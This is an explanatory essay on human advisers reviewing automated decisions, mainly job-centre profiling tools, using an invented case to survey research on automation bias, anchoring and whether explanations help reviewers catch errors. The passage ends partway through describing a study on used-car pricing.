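# Human review of automated decisions: when can an adviser disagree with the system?

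## What an adviser does when validating an automated decision

In human review of automated decisions, an employee checks what a computer system proposes about a person before the proposal takes effect. Banks do this with loans, hospitals with diagnoses, and job centres when they sort unemployed people into groups that get more or less help. The employee is the adviser, whatever their job title. The system's proposal (a score, a category or a decision) is the recommendation, and the reasons beside it on the screen are the explanation. An override is a decision by the adviser that differs from the recommendation.

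Job centres are a common example. According to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*, 78% of public employment services in its mostly wealthy member countries use a profiling tool, which estimates how far a jobseeker is from finding work. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) describes Portugal's system, which rates a person's risk of staying unemployed as low, medium or high. A counsellor then makes the final decision and chooses the support, such as retraining or help with a CV.

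Organisations keep a person involved partly because of the law. EU data protection rules generally prohibit decisions with serious effects on people that rest solely on automated processing, as Palmiotto explains in *When Is a Decision Automated?* (2024), so whether a decision is lawful can depend on whether the adviser's part counts as meaningful human involvement. Organisations also hope that people will catch errors and judge unusual cases better than software does, as Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). Bainbridge gave another reason in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), observing that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

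### One jobseeker, one recommendation

Marta, an invented example, is 57 and has worked most of her life as a payroll clerk. When the furniture chain that employs her closes its office, she registers as unemployed. The job centre's system combines her age, schooling, address and work history from government registers with her answers to an online questionnaire. It recommends classing her as having low prospects of finding work within a year and lists three reasons: she is over 55, she spent fourteen of the last sixty months without work, and her district has few vacancies for payroll clerks.

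The adviser opens Marta's file while she sits across the desk, and has three options. The adviser can accept the recommendation with one click, which gives Marta a twelve-week retraining course and a counselling session every fortnight. The adviser can instead change the category to "medium" and type a line of justification, in which case Marta gets only a monthly phone call. Or the adviser can escalate the file to a supervisor or to whoever maintains the data, which delays the decision.

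An override can therefore do harm. If Marta was going to struggle for a year, the adviser's change to "medium" takes away help she needed. This is a mistaken override, because the recommendation was right and the adviser's decision was wrong. If she was going to find a job in two months anyway, the same change is a corrective override, and the place on the course goes to someone who needs it. Neither Marta nor the adviser can tell on the day which it is. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports the field experiment closest to Marta's case, which followed counsellors at a public employment service in the EU from October 2019 to June 2020. The researchers collected the jobseekers' actual outcomes in December 2021, and the counsellors got no feedback on the accuracy of their judgements.

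Advisers can also err by accepting a wrong recommendation, which is called overreliance whatever the cause. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. Another is time pressure: an adviser with nine minutes left and a full waiting room can over-rely on a system without trusting it at all. The override rate, the share of reviewed cases in which advisers override the system, doesn't distinguish between these causes.

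A system's risk rating sometimes affects a case before an adviser makes a decision. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave applications more or less scrutiny depending on the level. Palmiotto recounts that the Home Office defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". That may be literally true. Officers could still reject any conclusion, but the rating had already determined how closely they examined the application.

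### Where "low prospects" comes from, and what the adviser sees of it

The simplest systems apply fixed rules. Greece's employment service has used one since 2018. It sorts jobseekers into five groups using a questionnaire of about thirty questions, and counsellors can move a person to another group. If Marta's job centre worked like this, somebody would have written a rule such as "over 55 and more than twelve months without work: low", and the adviser could read it and see why it applied to her.

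A statistical score, by contrast, is based on the records of past jobseekers. Software finds which characteristics went together with finding work and applies the pattern to the new jobseeker. The Estonian tool OTT uses about sixty variables and combines the results of many decision trees. *Decision support tool „OTT“ for employment counsellors in the Estonian PES* (Leinuste, 2021) shows an example of what the counsellor sees: a 36% probability of moving into employment, which the tool labels "very low", an 18% probability of returning to unemployment, and the main factors. The counsellor has no written rule to check. A model of this kind need not have one fixed weight for age, since being 57 may count heavily for a payroll clerk and hardly at all for a nurse.

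A language model, which produces text from text, could take Marta's CV and the adviser's notes and write both a recommendation and the reasons for it. Employment services seem to use language models mostly for other things so far. Austria's has a chatbot for questions about occupations and training, and the OECD describes help with drafting jobseekers' action plans more as an opportunity than as something services already do. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in social security* likewise finds that AI is used mainly in client support, back-office work and fraud detection. If language models start proposing decisions about people, the adviser's position will change in at least one way, because a letter in Marta's file could affect the result even though no form has a field for it, and nobody could list in advance which facts count.

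Explanations also vary, and the type matters to an adviser looking for grounds to disagree. Marta's three reasons are a ranked list of factors. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, half the job centres showed counsellors a list of six factors, produced by a method called SHAP, which uses cooperative game theory to credit each fact about a person with a share of the score. For a high-risk rating, the screen listed only the factors that had pushed the risk up. If Marta had held a recent accounting certificate that counted in her favour, a display like this would have left it out.

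Another type, called a counterfactual explanation, gives a change that would have led to a different result, for instance "with five months out of work instead of fourteen, the category would be medium". This is more useful for checking because it identifies an entry that could change the category. However, it only describes the model. Changing the entry would change Marta's category, but not necessarily her actual chances of getting a job.

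The written account is the easiest to read and probably the hardest to check. "Marta's experience is an asset, but limited local demand suggests she will need intensive support" sounds like a colleague's judgement but gives the adviser nothing to verify. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) warns that text in the form of an explanation can serve only to win approval. The paper is about software agents, but the concern also applies to casework. Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice come with the condition under which it would have been different. Lumbroso concedes that this condition can also be false, but the adviser could at least test it by changing the entry and seeing whether the category changes.

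### Three ways to disagree with it

Suppose the adviser thinks something is off. It makes a large difference what.

*A fact is wrong.* Marta says that for nine of the fourteen months she was recorded as idle, she worked across the border for an employer that the national register does not cover, and she has the payslips. This is the easiest kind of disagreement for an adviser to act on, because it only requires correcting the entry and running the system again. The hard part is noticing the error. The Dutch profiling tool began with twenty items, nearly all from the jobseeker's own questionnaire, and an adviser could go through those in a conversation. The Flemish tool uses more than 400 characteristics, according to the OECD, which is too many for an adviser to go through with Marta.

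*A relevant fact is missing.* A former colleague has opened an accounting firm and offered Marta a job, in writing, starting in seven weeks. Every entry in her record is correct, but the system has no field for job offers, so a second run returns "low" again. The adviser can bring the offer into the decision only by overriding the result, and has a strong case for doing so if the organisation allows it. There is some evidence that advisers know things of this sort. *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling* (Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2024) compared selection by algorithm with selection by counsellors in Flanders and found that the counsellors appear to hold valuable private information about people's prospects that the risk score does not capture.

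*The rule or the weighting is wrong for this person.* The adviser accepts that Marta is 57 but thinks age should count for little in payroll work, where employers like experience. The adviser can perhaps override her category for that reason, but the override doesn't change the weight, so the system will treat the next 57-year-old payroll clerk the same way.

Advisers also have the most reason to doubt their own judgement here. The counsellors whom Wan and colleagues observed tended to lower the risk rating of college graduates, while the model associated a degree with higher risk. When the screen listed education among the reasons for a high-risk rating, the accuracy of the final assessments fell by about ten percentage points more than in other high-risk cases. The size of that figure is uncertain because the researchers randomised six job centres rather than individual counsellors, and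 the pandemic began halfway through the study.

The direction is still a warning. Wan and colleagues add that in other situations an adviser's prior belief may include something true that the model lacks, and that an organisation cannot know beforehand which situation it is in.

It can be hard to tell a wrong fact from a wrong weight. *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment*, by Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues, examines a Danish model that relies partly on the jobseeker's own estimate of how long finding work will take. Suppose Marta, a week after losing her job, answered "more than a year". The entry accurately records her answer. An adviser who thinks she was just having a bad week objects to the weight the model gives to an answer that reflected her mood.

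Other faults of weighting show up only across many files, so an adviser reviewing individual cases can't see them. For example, a prototype of the Flemish tool was more accurate than a rules-based alternative (66% against 58%) but also more likely to discriminate against jobseekers of foreign origin. Escalation makes more sense than an override for objections of this kind. Sterz and colleagues suggest something similar for software that assesses university applicants. They say it may be enough if the reviewer can disregard the output and forward possible problems to the provider.

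Disagreeing with the system's reasons is also different from disagreeing with its result. Suppose the adviser corrects Marta's fourteen months to five and the system still returns "low", because her age and the thin local job market are enough to produce that result. The adviser is right to keep the recommendation, and the override rate will not reflect the correction. An adviser who treats a single false reason as a refutation of the result will override too often. The result can also be wrong when all three reasons are true, as in the case of the job offer, which an adviser will miss if they treat a true list of reasons as proof of the result.

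### What it takes to disagree

Bainbridge's paper is about chemical plants and flight decks, but it also describes the adviser's problem well. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, much of which is watching the automatic system for faults. People do this badly. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An adviser talking to Marta is not watching a dial, so the half-hour limit does not apply, but the adviser may also be looking for rare faults. The OECD reports that 95% of the Estonian tool's predictions are correct, and that a job mediation counsellor there has 220 to 320 clients. If that accuracy held evenly across caseloads, each counsellor would have 11 to 16 wrong predictions to find, none of them marked as wrong.

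More fundamentally, Bainbridge asks on what basis a human can decide that a computer is wrong if the organisation installed it because human judgement was not good enough. A plant operator cannot redo the calculation and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". Marta's adviser can also check the result by talking to Marta, an option for which the plant operator mostly had no equivalent.

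The first of four conditions for real disagreement is therefore that the adviser has *information the system lacks*, such as the payslips or the offer letter. An adviser who sees only the same entries as the system has only a hunch to set against its calculation, like the operators in Bainbridge's control room.

The adviser also needs *time and skill to use that information*. Estonian job mediation counsellors have about twenty minutes of counselling time per client, according to Leinuste. Six months after the tool went live, seminars with counsellors showed that their knowledge of it was patchy and that the user manual had not been enough.

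The adviser also needs *authority to change the result*. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", where a person only seems able to influence the system. A "medium" button would be a pseudo-option if Marta were sent to the retraining course whether or not the adviser pressed it.

Finally, advisers must face *no penalty for using that authority*. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), notes that people may avoid overriding a recommendation because they fear the consequences, particularly if it later proves correct. In Poland, advisers formally had the power to change a jobseeker's category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above.

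These conditions overlap with the four that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The last also requires the adviser to want to prevent harm. An adviser with the offer letter, half an hour to spare, a working button and a tolerant manager can still click "accept" just to go to lunch. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating work might make good intentions more likely, but notes that designers may not be able to prevent bad ones.

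## How seeing a recommendation changes an adviser's judgement

Reading the system's recommendation can change what an adviser thinks, so even one with the payslips, half an hour to spare and a tolerant manager may not disagree with it. If Marta's adviser had met her before opening the file, they might have put her chance of finding work within a year at about even, because although she is 57, she knows payroll thoroughly and interviews well. An adviser who has just read "low" may settle on one in three and sincerely say that this is their own opinion.

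Part of this shift is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first figure one sees and adjust too little. The recommendation also gives the adviser an answer before the conversation begins, so they may ask fewer questions and never learn about Marta's job offer. It can also affect how they interpret ambiguous remarks. If Marta says she would rather not start all over again, an adviser who has read "low" may hear a lack of motivation, when they might otherwise have heard a preference for payroll work.

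The evidence for anchoring is fairly direct. There is also decent evidence that people look for less information once they have a recommendation, but little evidence that they interpret ambiguous facts in its favour.

### Anchoring

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested anchoring by changing when people saw the advice. They gave 150 Spanish adults three criminal cases to judge, each with seven witness testimonies and an estimate of guilt that supposedly came from an AI system. In the third case, the estimate contradicted the testimonies. One group saw the estimate, confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgement. The other group judged each case before seeing the estimate.

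In the misleading case, 66% of the people who judged first gave the answer that the testimonies supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong estimate. Correct estimates helped by about the same amount. In the other two cases, 63% of the people who saw the estimates first got both right, compared with 35% of those who judged unaided. If a job centre's system is right more often than its advisers, anchoring their judgements to it will therefore improve the average decision, but the few people whose recommendation is wrong will be worse off.

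More surprisingly, only 25 of the 150 people given the wrong estimate ended up agreeing with it. They could answer high, medium or low, and 58 gave the right answer while 67 chose "medium". Fewer than half of those who rejected the estimate therefore got the case right. An organisation that tracked only disagreement would have seen five in six reviewers reject a faulty recommendation, and might have thought its review step was working well. Some of the 67 may have been unsure anyway, since a third of the people who judged without advice also got this case wrong.

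Making a judgement before seeing the system's estimate gave people little lasting protection against its errors. When those who had judged first saw the wrong estimate and had to confirm or change it, their accuracy dropped from 66% to 43%. This was not significantly better than the 34% in the group that had not judged first.

Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100, using only testimonies that pointed clearly one way. When the testimonies pointed to innocence and the estimate to guilt, people who had seen the estimate rated the probability of guilt at 28 on average, compared with 18 among those who had not. The ten-point difference is modest, but the researchers had deliberately made the cases easy. An adviser forecasting Marta's next twelve months has no evidence as clear as five witnesses who agree.

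### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the adviser accepts Marta's "low" rating although she has a job offer. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, takes this distinction from older research on automation, and it applies just as well in a job centre. Suppose the system had rated Marta "high prospects", but she had just begun caring for her father and could work only in the mornings. An adviser who would normally ask about such things may not do so if nothing on the screen suggests a problem.

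In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had eighty students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always right. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

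Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, found that the students underrated the aid, which counts against the idea that they trusted it too much. They thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students with the aid also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events on average, compared with about 84 for students without it. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that the unaided students outperformed the others, but by the figures in the NASA report this holds only for the events that the aid failed to announce.

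The students who followed instructions that the instruments contradicted may have seen the readings and believed the computer instead, or they may not have looked. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. Skitka told them how reliable each source was, varied those figures between questions, and asked each time which engine they would shut down. The students mostly followed the more reliable source, and on average they showed no preference for the computer. A similar scenario about a car, with 69 other students, gave the same average result. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator had failed to check the instruments before acting.

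If that is right, an adviser who has Marta's payslips will probably weigh them sensibly. But an adviser who has read "low" may never ask what she was doing during those fourteen months. The scenarios were also easier than a real case, because advisers are not normally told that a jobseeker's account is, say, 80% reliable.

Trained professionals made the same mistake in a more realistic setting. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit alert system reported an engine fire that did not exist. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

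Mosier, Skitka and Heers also studied pilots in simulated flights. When explaining their decisions, the pilots tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that people interpret the facts in a system's favour, but it concerns memory after the event, which may differ from perception at the time. It still matters for casework because advisers write up their reasons after the conversation. An adviser could fill in a detail from the category and honestly record that Marta seemed unmotivated.

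### Radiologists who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists had to assign each image a category on the standard BI-RADS scale. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of the images when the suggestion was right and for 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for those with moderate experience, and 82% and 46% for the most experienced. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as likely as the least experienced to choose the right category, but still got most of those images wrong.

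These percentages somewhat overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions. The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so part of the gap reflects how much the right suggestions helped them. The experiment did not measure how they would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the researchers only simulated the system, so the results cannot carry over directly to practice.

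*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did include a comparison without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of these cases. Readers caught a median of 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with the AI. The additional misses are omission errors by experienced professionals, and the 32-point drop is about as large as the gap between the two groups in the first courtroom experiment.

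The software had also wrongly flagged 14 healthy cases, but readers did better on these with the AI, clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the software displayed three prompts. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with the prompts. The prompts had scores of 10 and 35 out of 100, which may have reassured readers. Ten readers and 14 cases are too few to establish why readers improved.

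The readers' eye movements give some support to the idea that people search less. On the cancers that the software missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while the share of cancers they caught fell by almost half, so they must also have judged what they saw differently. Skitka's explanation, that people simply fail to look, probably doesn't cover this case.

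In the test by Taib and colleagues, the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. With a more ordinary share of errors, the same narrowing of attention can help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and were better at telling which had cancer when they had AI support. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they spent more time on the areas the software had flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Dividing attention this way works well as long as the software flags the right areas.

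Other medical studies found that clinicians followed wrong advice less often. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* mentions a study from Milan in which readers followed deliberately incorrect recommendations in about a third of cases. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites another in which clinicians accepted a false automated diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. The rate depends heavily on the task and on how the researchers chose the errors, so none of these numbers is a good estimate for advisers in general.

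The omission result is perhaps the most relevant to job centres. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. The equivalent for a jobseeker is a "high prospects" rating, which leads to little help and gives the adviser no reason to look further. Someone who needs help but gets this rating depends on the adviser to ask questions that the screen doesn't prompt.

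### People who reject good advice

People can also trust a system too little. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) summarises a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people who learned that an algorithm could err avoided using it, even though its forecasts were better than the human alternative. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. There is equally good evidence for the opposite, algorithm appreciation. In one experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore, 88% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendation to a person's.

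Feedback may explain much of the difference. In the 2015 experiment, people who had received no feedback on the algorithm's performance were either indifferent to its advice or preferred it. Job centre advisers get lopsided feedback. A jobseeker rated "high prospects" who is still unemployed a year later keeps coming back, so the adviser sees that the system was wrong. One rated "low" who finds a job in six weeks may stop coming. An adviser could reasonably learn to distrust the high ratings without ever finding out that the low ones are wrong as often.

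Sele and Chugunova's own experiment tested what happens when people may adjust a recommendation. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high school students had ranked on a maths test. For each of 20 students, participants saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject, along with a recommended prediction. They could choose whether the recommendation came from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to accept the recommendation as the final prediction, while the other could change it.

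Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its predictions and about 73% of the time when they could change them. However, the changes made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points in the group that could adjust them and 17.4 in the group that could not.

Participants were also no better at catching the worst recommendations, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that human reviewers will stop a system's largest errors. They changed 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60% of those in the worst quarter, which were at least 26 points off. When they changed a recommendation, they moved the worst ones by less (9.6 points against 11.3).

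It is less clear that automation bias caused participants to miss large errors, because they were just as bad at spotting them when the recommendation came from another person. A simpler explanation is that they saw only the nine facts that the model had used. When a prediction is 30 points off, it is usually because the student is unusual in some way that those facts do not show, so nothing on the screen looks wrong. Marta's adviser would be in the same position if they never spoke to her. When participants did change a recommendation, they moved it slightly more, by about 0.9 points, if it came from a person rather than the model.

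### People who follow advice when it fits

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are general attitudes to a system. An adviser may instead follow the same system for some people and not for others, which researchers call selective adherence. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* describes a worrying version, in which people rely on automated predictions when these match stereotypes.

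Green and Chen (2019) found a similar pattern with risk scores for criminal defendants. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants were more likely to follow the algorithm when its score confirmed what they already believed, predicting a high risk for a black defendant or a low risk for a white one.

In Marta's job centre, an adviser who thinks people over 55 are hard to place would accept "low" for her without question. The same adviser might query "low" for a 30-year-old graduate and uncover a job offer. Each decision could be sensible on its own, but over a year the adviser's scrutiny would benefit graduates more than older clerks. Wan and colleagues observed counsellors who tended to lower graduates' risk ratings, which shows how ordinary the underlying belief can be.

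Selective adherence is also hard to detect from the usual figures, such as the override rate. An adviser who overrides one case in ten looks independent, even if nearly all of those overrides were for people the adviser sympathised with.

### How far this carries over to offices

A field experiment in college admissions is the best reason to doubt that these results apply to real decisions. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, worked with a selective American university that showed its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers built two models that had similar overall accuracy but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. They randomly chose which model's score the officer would see for each of 19,545 applications.

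Applicants who happened to get the more favourable of two scores were not meaningfully more likely to win a place, even when the scores were far apart. If people always adjusted their judgement towards the score they saw, an experiment of this size should have shown it.

The experiment cannot rule out that scores influenced the officers, because they saw one for every applicant. It was also not designed to test whether their decisions were right. The officers had other information too, including essays and recommendation letters. The university meant the score as a rough signal of which files deserved attention and attached no automatic consequence to it, so an officer could ignore a 3 without taking any extra step. Marta's adviser sees a proposed decision with a button that accepts it, and has to type a justification to do anything else. This setup is much closer to the courtroom experiments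 of Agudo and colleagues.

American judges seem to resemble the admissions officers. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which giving judges a pretrial risk score had little overall effect. They also describe a Virginia study in which higher scores did lead to longer sentences, although judges made exceptions for young defendants and used the scores less over time. A caseworker whose manager reads the override figures may feel less free to disagree than judges, who are used to deciding for themselves.

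Experiments can also understate how easily advisers miss errors at work, because they contain far more errors than most working systems. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the 40 main suggestions were wrong, as were a third of the estimates in the study by Agudo and colleagues. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. By that account, an adviser with a tool that is right 95% of the time would be less alert than the participants in these studies. Improving the tool would reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

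The order in which advisers see correct and wrong recommendations also matters. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Agudo and colleagues put the wrong estimate last, so that participants in both studies would have some confidence in the system before it failed. A new tool that performs well in its first weeks would give advisers the same confidence.

Adding a second reviewer may not help. Skitka ran the flight simulator again with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as those working alone. What the reviewer feels responsible for could matter more, but it is hard for others to control. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant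 effect. The pilots who felt accountable may already have been more careful.

*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that language models make automation bias more likely, because fluent, assured text can convey more confidence than the output deserves. None of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A language model that rated Marta "low" could also give the adviser a well-written paragraph explaining why, and the adviser would then start the conversation with an argument in mind as well as a category.

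## Whether explanations help advisers reject wrong recommendations

The adviser's screen shows three reasons for Marta's "low" rating. A manager worried about automation bias might hope that these reasons protect Marta, because an adviser can question a reason more easily than a score. One reason is "Fourteen of the last sixty months without work", but Marta has brought payslips for nine of those fourteen months. On the manager's view, an explanation helps because it gives the adviser something to check.

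According to the persuasion account, an explanation is an argument for the recommendation, so people find the recommendation more convincing whether or not it is right. Marta's adviser, for example, reads three reasons to believe "low" and none to doubt it.

### What each account predicts

Whether explanations help advisers check recommendations or mainly persuade them, advisers should accept more of the right recommendations. They should reject more of the wrong ones if explanations help them check, and fewer if explanations mainly persuade. An experiment therefore has to report how often advisers accept right recommendations separately from how often they reject wrong ones, because persuasion alone can raise overall accuracy.

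Explanations can raise the overall accuracy of advisers' decisions while making advisers less likely to reject wrong recommendations. Suppose a job centre's system is right about 95 of every 100 jobseekers, and that overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. Without explanations, the advisers accept 80% of the right recommendations and reject 40% of the wrong ones, so they make 76 + 2 = 78 correct decisions. If explanations make them ten percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, they accept 90% of the right ones and reject 30% of the wrong ones, so they make an average of 85.5 + 1.5 = 87 correct decisions.

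More generally, if the system is right with probability *p* and the explanation raises acceptance of both correct and incorrect recommendations by *x* points, accuracy changes by *px* − (1 − *p*)*x*, or (2*p* − 1)*x*. Accuracy therefore rises whenever the system is right more than half the time. An organisation that only wants more correct decisions might be happy with that, although it could get the same benefit more simply by removing the "medium" button. But if it employs advisers to catch errors, the explanation has made them worse at it, because they now reject fewer wrong recommendations.

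### Explanations when people are as accurate as the system

Much of the early evidence in favour of explanations does not show that they help people reject wrong recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tabulated experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions, and found that the system alone would have done better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the software's help. The software was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people follow it more often would have looked like a success, even if it did not help them notice the software's mistakes.

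Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the system did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, an estimate of how likely it was to be right. Others also saw an explanation, which was either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for an answer to the logic question.

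The explanations produced no significant average gain on any of the three tasks. With beer reviews, for example, participants were right 89% of the time when they saw only the system's confidence and 88% when they also saw the words that supported the recommendation. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer helped when the system was right and did harm when it was wrong, as the persuasion account predicts.

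Book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the system's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect that most people could spot the system's mistakes on this task. Participants learned the correct answer after each review, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to be wary. Advisers rarely get such prompt feedback. Marta's outcome, for example, will not be known for a year.

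The researchers also tried highlighting the words that supported the opposite answer, which in Marta's case would mean showing her accounting certificate as well as her age. This seemed to make people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but they also benefited less when the system was right, and overall accuracy did not improve. Highlights a researcher chose by hand did no better than the software's. Still, 70% of those who saw them with beer reviews called the system's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A job centre that surveys its advisers about a new explanation screen could therefore get favourable answers without learning how many errors they catch.

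### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, and are not simply easily swayed, as the experiments by Bansal and colleagues might suggest. They also argue that most earlier explanations took about as much effort to check as the task took to do. For example, someone who must read a whole passage to verify an explanation of it has little reason to use the explanation.

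The experiment used mazes because their difficulty could be controlled. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI system recommended the right one 80% of the time. The explanation was a line drawn through the maze from the start to the recommended exit. When the recommendation was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong exits about as often with the line as without it. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, they accepted fewer wrong exits with the line. Following a line to see whether it hits a wall takes much less time than solving a maze of that size alone.

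The researchers then gave the same path as the line in words ("left, up, right, up") beside the maze, so readers had to trace each step themselves. The written directions neither reduced nor increased overreliance. The lack of an increase counts against a simple persuasion account, in which any explanation makes people more trusting, although a list of directions is not very persuasive writing.

In the most extreme version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed the system to a wrong exit. The program could colour the line only because it had information about where the error was, so this result does not show that a clear enough explanation would eliminate overreliance in a job centre. If the job centre's system could detect that it was wrong about Marta, it would not need an adviser to find the error.

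Rewards mattered too. When a correct answer earned people 50 cents instead of one cent, they accepted fewer wrong exits.

Checking a recommendation is worthwhile for an adviser when the effort is worth less than the chance of an error multiplied by the value of catching it. Suppose an adviser expects one recommendation in twenty to be wrong, and a proper check takes six minutes. The adviser would expect to spend two hours on checks for every error found. If an explanation cuts each check to one minute, that time falls to twenty minutes. If the explanation is another paragraph to read and the check still takes six minutes, the adviser has even less reason to check.

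The maze tasks may make explanations look more helpful than they would be for predictions about people. Every wrong recommendation came with a path that visibly broke the rules, so anyone who looked carefully enough would find the error. When a prediction about a person is wrong, its explanation may contain no visible error.

### Written reasons for predictions about people

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran an experiment that looks much more like casework. They showed 320 people short tables of facts about individuals. Half judged whether a person's income was above a certain level, and half judged whether a secondary school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o. One group received no explanation, while the other three read explanations in neutral, somewhat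 persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

Participants followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The somewhat persuasive wording had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive wording seemed to add little, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness. An organisation therefore cannot assume that neutral wording leaves reliance unchanged, because it produced the clearest increase here.

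The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy. To find out why, the researchers analyzed right and wrong predictions separately and found that explanations had increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits the persuasion account well.

Checking the explanation would fail here because its reasons can be true even when the prediction is wrong. One profile describes a 17-year-old who studies five to ten hours a week and has never failed a class. If the model predicts a pass and the explanation lists those facts, they are true and favour a pass. Some students like that fail anyway. The prediction would then be reasonable but false, and a reader could check the explanation line by line without finding an error. Marta's "low" could be wrong in the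 same way.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) give more precise figures for the two rates. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, technical details and a recommendation from a language model that was right 75% of the time. Three car experts had decided the correct answers beforehand.

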